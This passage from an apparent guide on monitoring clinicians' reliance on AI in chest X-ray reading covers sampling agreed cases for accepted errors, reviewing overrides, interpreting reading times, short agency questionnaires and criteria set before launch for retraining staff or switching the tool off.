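The departments look identical until someone checks the cases. Checking only the overrides would show that the second department's are less often right, but it would miss the 90 errors its clinicians accepted. Finding those requires sampling the 980 agreements. A blind re-read of 100 agreements from each department should find about nine errors in the second and probably none in the first.

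A trial of chest X-ray software, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, is a model for reviewing disagreements between readers and AI on a large scale. Expert radiologists examined 26,505 disagreements, 94% of the total. Some patients were later diagnosed with cancer after a reader had dismissed the AI's finding, but on review only a few of these dismissals were definite errors. A hospital should therefore record both whether an override turned out to be wrong and whether it was reasonable at the time.

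Reading times are most informative when the hospital separates films the AI marked from films it did not. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the time spent on unmarked films from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds and left the time spent on marked films unchanged. The drop could be a sensible saving or the first sign that readers have stopped searching unmarked films, and the hospital can learn which only from the re-reads. It should use median times, because a doctor who leaves a film open while she sees a patient will appear to have studied it for half an hour.

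For the sense of agency, a hospital has to make do with a few plain statements until someone validates a questionnaire for diagnosis. After a handful of randomly chosen cases each month, clinicians could rate their agreement with these:

- I formed my own view of this case.
- I felt free to reject the AI's advice.
- I could defend this decision without referring to the AI.

The hospital should also ask the first and third questions before launch, without mentioning AI, as a baseline. The answers should go to someone other than the clinicians' managers, because clinicians may otherwise report feeling free even when they don't.

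Before launch, the hospital should decide what result on each check would lead it to change the display, retrain staff or switch the tool off. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away poor results. It should also restart the comparisons whenever the supplier updates the software, because a new version may make different mistakes from the ones clinicians have learned to catch.
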